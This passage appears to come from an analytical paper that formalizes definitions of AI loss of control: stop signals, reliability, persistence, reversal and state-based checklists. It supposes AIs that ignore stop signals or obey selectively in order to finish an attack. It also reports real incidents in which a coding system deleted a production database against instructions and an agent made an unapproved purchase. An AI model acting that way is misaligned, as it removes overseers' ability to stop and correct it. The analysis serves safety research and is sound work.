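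To express "extremely costly", the engineer can attach a cost to each human move and find the strategy with the lowest worst-case cost. Suppose people could return the out-of-reach AI to supervision by cutting a region's power, at a cost of $50 billion. They could then regain control, but somebody would have to decide whether $50 billion is extreme. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) bases its emergency plan on the distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. Under this plan, governments need response plans for cases where recovery is extremely costly. They also need to invest beforehand, for example in physical shutdown systems for energy infrastructure, so that recovery that would have been impossible becomes extremely costly instead. Formally, such an investment gives people a new move without changing the AI or its past behavior.

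"Outside of anyone's control" could mean that no single person can stop the AI, or that everyone acting together cannot. One of Gruetzemacher's examples is a society so dependent on AI systems that it cannot collectively decide to switch them off. This society would count as in control under a formula about what the whole group can enforce, because the systems would stop if everyone pressed the switch. But the formula assumes that the group can coordinate, which this society cannot do.

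The change from "no clear path" to "extremely costly or impossible" also matters, because the earlier example of an AI that alternates between listening and busy behind a green lamp fits only the first phrase. One stop signal at the right moment would stop it, so stopping it is neither costly nor impossible. But nobody can tell which moment is right, so there is no clear path. To formalize "clear", the engineer needs the set of positions compatible with what people have seen.

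### Two meanings of "reliably"

Suppose two companies each run many copies of a model, and operators send every copy one stop signal a day. At the first company, each copy ignores a random 5 percent of its signals. At the second, 95 percent of the copies obey every signal and the other 5 percent obey none, but nobody knows which copies those are.

On any given day, about 95 percent of signals work in both companies. If "reliably" means that at least 90 percent of attempts succeed across all possible traces, both companies can reliably stop their models. If it means that at least 90 percent succeed within each trace, only the first can. After twenty days, the chance that a given copy has ignored every signal is practically zero in the first company but 5 percent in the second.

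Formally, a requirement on the share of successes across traces is a condition on the whole set of traces and their probabilities. A requirement on the share within one trace over an infinite future is like R2, because no finite record can show whether it is met. If the requirement covers only the last hundred attempts, a history variable is enough.

Neither percentage rules out an AI that chooses when to disobey. An AI might obey 95 percent of stop signals and ignore only those that would interrupt an attack. "Reliably" excludes such an AI only if it means that the signal works whatever the AI is trying to do, which again requires a strategy.

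Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "reliably" to the context, but their numerical example, equipment that works 95 percent of the time, fits the reading within one trace. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to "reliably predict or steer" an AI system. Predicting is a separate requirement from steering, because an AI that follows every instruction but decides at random whatever the instructions leave open is easy to steer but hard to predict.

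If occasional failures count as loss of control, people have already lost control of some AI systems. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that deleted a company's production database even though its instructions forbade any changes, and an agent that bought something without asking the user. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) counts even a chatbot getting around a guardrail as technically a loss of control.

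Stix and colleagues argue that the Code of Practice is not meant to include such cases, because it classifies loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the EU market. Two other passages in the Code support this reading. Under one, companies should resolve doubts about the Code's list of risks by considering the probability and severity of harm. The other lists "lack of performance reliability" as a possible source of systemic risk, which suggests that unreliability alone is not yet loss of control. But this argument excludes only small failures, so it doesn't settle whether a company may release a model if one copy in twenty can never be stopped.

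### Time, damage and reversal

"Losing" and "no longer able" imply that people once had control, so taken literally they exclude an AI that nobody could ever stop. Chin and colleagues mention a skeptic who argues that people never had control and so cannot lose it. The literal meaning is that people could stop the AI at some earlier step and cannot now, and one bit of memory is enough to express this. Regulators probably do not intend the literal meaning, since an AI that was uncontrollable from its first day would be at least as dangerous as one that became uncontrollable later.

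Whether an AI "diverges from authorized constraints" may also depend on the past. An engineer can check a ban on major actions during a stop signal without any memory of earlier events, but needs a monitor like the one for R1 if people authorize actions one at a time.

A history variable also works well for severity. Stix and colleagues use economic damage as a proxy for severity and set their lower boundary at about $1.4 billion, which they adapt from a US government risk assessment. The engineer can add a running total of the damage to the state and require that the total stay below $1.4 billion, which is a safety property.

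Persistence is less straightforward because it can mean either how long a harm lasts or how hard it is to interrupt. Suppose an AI causes two blackouts. The first lasts a hundred days because nobody presses a button that would end it immediately. The second ends by itself after two days, but nothing could have ended it sooner. A timer can record that the first blackout lasted longer, but showing that the second was harder to interrupt requires the transition model.

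Stix and colleagues define persistence as the difficulty of interrupting harm but measure it by economic damage, arguing that harm that is harder to interrupt usually lasts longer and costs more. This is plausible on average, but the measure would rank the two blackouts in the wrong order. They also use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so each of the twelve scenarios on their graph has the same score on both axes, and the graph provides no separate evidence about persistence.

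Persistence also does not mean irreversibility. The paper compares interrupting harm to stopping a row of falling dominoes without standing the fallen ones back up. If an AI deletes a database that has no backup, the loss is irreversible, but once the deletion is over, there is nothing left to interrupt.

Their Strict category requires the harm to be permanent. "Permanent" could mean that the harm will in fact never end, which no finite record can establish, because even harm that has lasted a century may still end. It could also mean that nothing people do could end the harm, which a transition model can establish without observing the future.

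Tkeshelashvili and colleagues explicitly include reversal, but the operator reverts *outcomes* in their summary and "the system to a previous safe state" in their introduction. If an AI publishes a confidential file and the operator then restores the AI from yesterday's backup, the system is back in a previous safe state, but the file is still public.

To tell whether a system has returned to a "previous safe state", the engineer needs a record of which safe states have already occurred. But if the state contains the full history, it grows at every step, so no state occurs twice and nobody can return the system to a previous one. The engineer therefore has to ignore the added history when deciding whether two states are the same.

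### Goals that need no action

Chin and colleagues exclude foregone conclusions from control because wanting the sun to rise does not give a person control over it. Their condition also excludes the clockwork AI, which idles from step 5 onward regardless of what the human signals. A person who wants it to be idle at step 6 gets what they want, but it would have been idle whatever they wanted.

They explain a foregone conclusion in two ways. The first is that people would achieve the goal through inaction. The second comes from the sunrise example, where the outcome is also the same whatever reasonable action people take. The two readings give different results for an AI that takes major actions only with approval. Someone who wants no major actions today can get this by doing nothing, so on the first reading the goal is a foregone conclusion and doesn't count toward control. On the second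 reading it does count, because the person could have approved an action. The second reading suits AI safety better, since engineers often want a machine to do nothing risky by default. On either reading, the engineer has to compare traces on which the person behaves differently.

People must also be able to change their goals later, which rules out the AI that listens to the human only at step 1.

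The words "plausibly attainable" create another difficulty. If an AI leaves a person only one option, the person may still reliably achieve the one goal that remains attainable. Chin and colleagues would call this a partial loss of control, because the person can no longer set goals in the other areas. A formal version of the definition would need a list of goals fixed in advance, or a record of what the person could achieve before the AI removed the other options.

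### The best state-based reading of each definition

Safety engineering provides the best general argument for defining loss of control by states. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety-critical industries, in which a hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss. Engineers list the hazards and the constraints that keep the system out of them. This is practical, but engineers need some model of what may follow from each state before they can decide which states are hazards.

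A state-based reading of the Code of Practice could be a checklist that an inspector could verify: the breaker works, authorized staff hold the passwords, and no copies of the model run elsewhere. But a model could pass every check and still ignore instructions, and the checklist would go out of date if the model found a way around the breaker.

For the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the checklist could cover what an AI needs to keep running. Gruetzemacher names five kinds of infrastructure: data centers, networks, robots, production and power. People who can switch off all five arguably control the AI, but they may be unwilling to do so, because a loss of power could cut off life support for a great many people. The report's definition depends on that harm, so a checklist of what people can switch off is not enough.

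A state-based version of the *Playbook*'s definition tracks a damage total and a timer. It captures everything that Stix and colleagues measured, but it can detect loss of control late. Stix and colleagues warn that loss of control may be a "creeping problem", in which people are already on the way to disaster although no damage has occurred, so the total would still be zero.

Of the published definitions, the one by Chin and colleagues most supports state definitions, because it defines goals as sets of states. Adding history to the state lets the definition cover goals about the past, such as having approved every major action. But Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to achieve goals and explicitly exclude success by chance alone, so being in a desired state is not enough for control.

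The best state-based reading of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' definition uses their warning levels, which run from 0 to 5. The lower levels depend mostly on what people have observed. Level 0 means nobody has seen any warning signs, and level 3 includes several incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments. A log of incidents is enough to assign these levels, so an AI with no observed warning signs would be at level 0 even if nobody could stop it. Level 5 also depends on what people can do, because it requires that control mechanisms have failed and corrective measures do not work.
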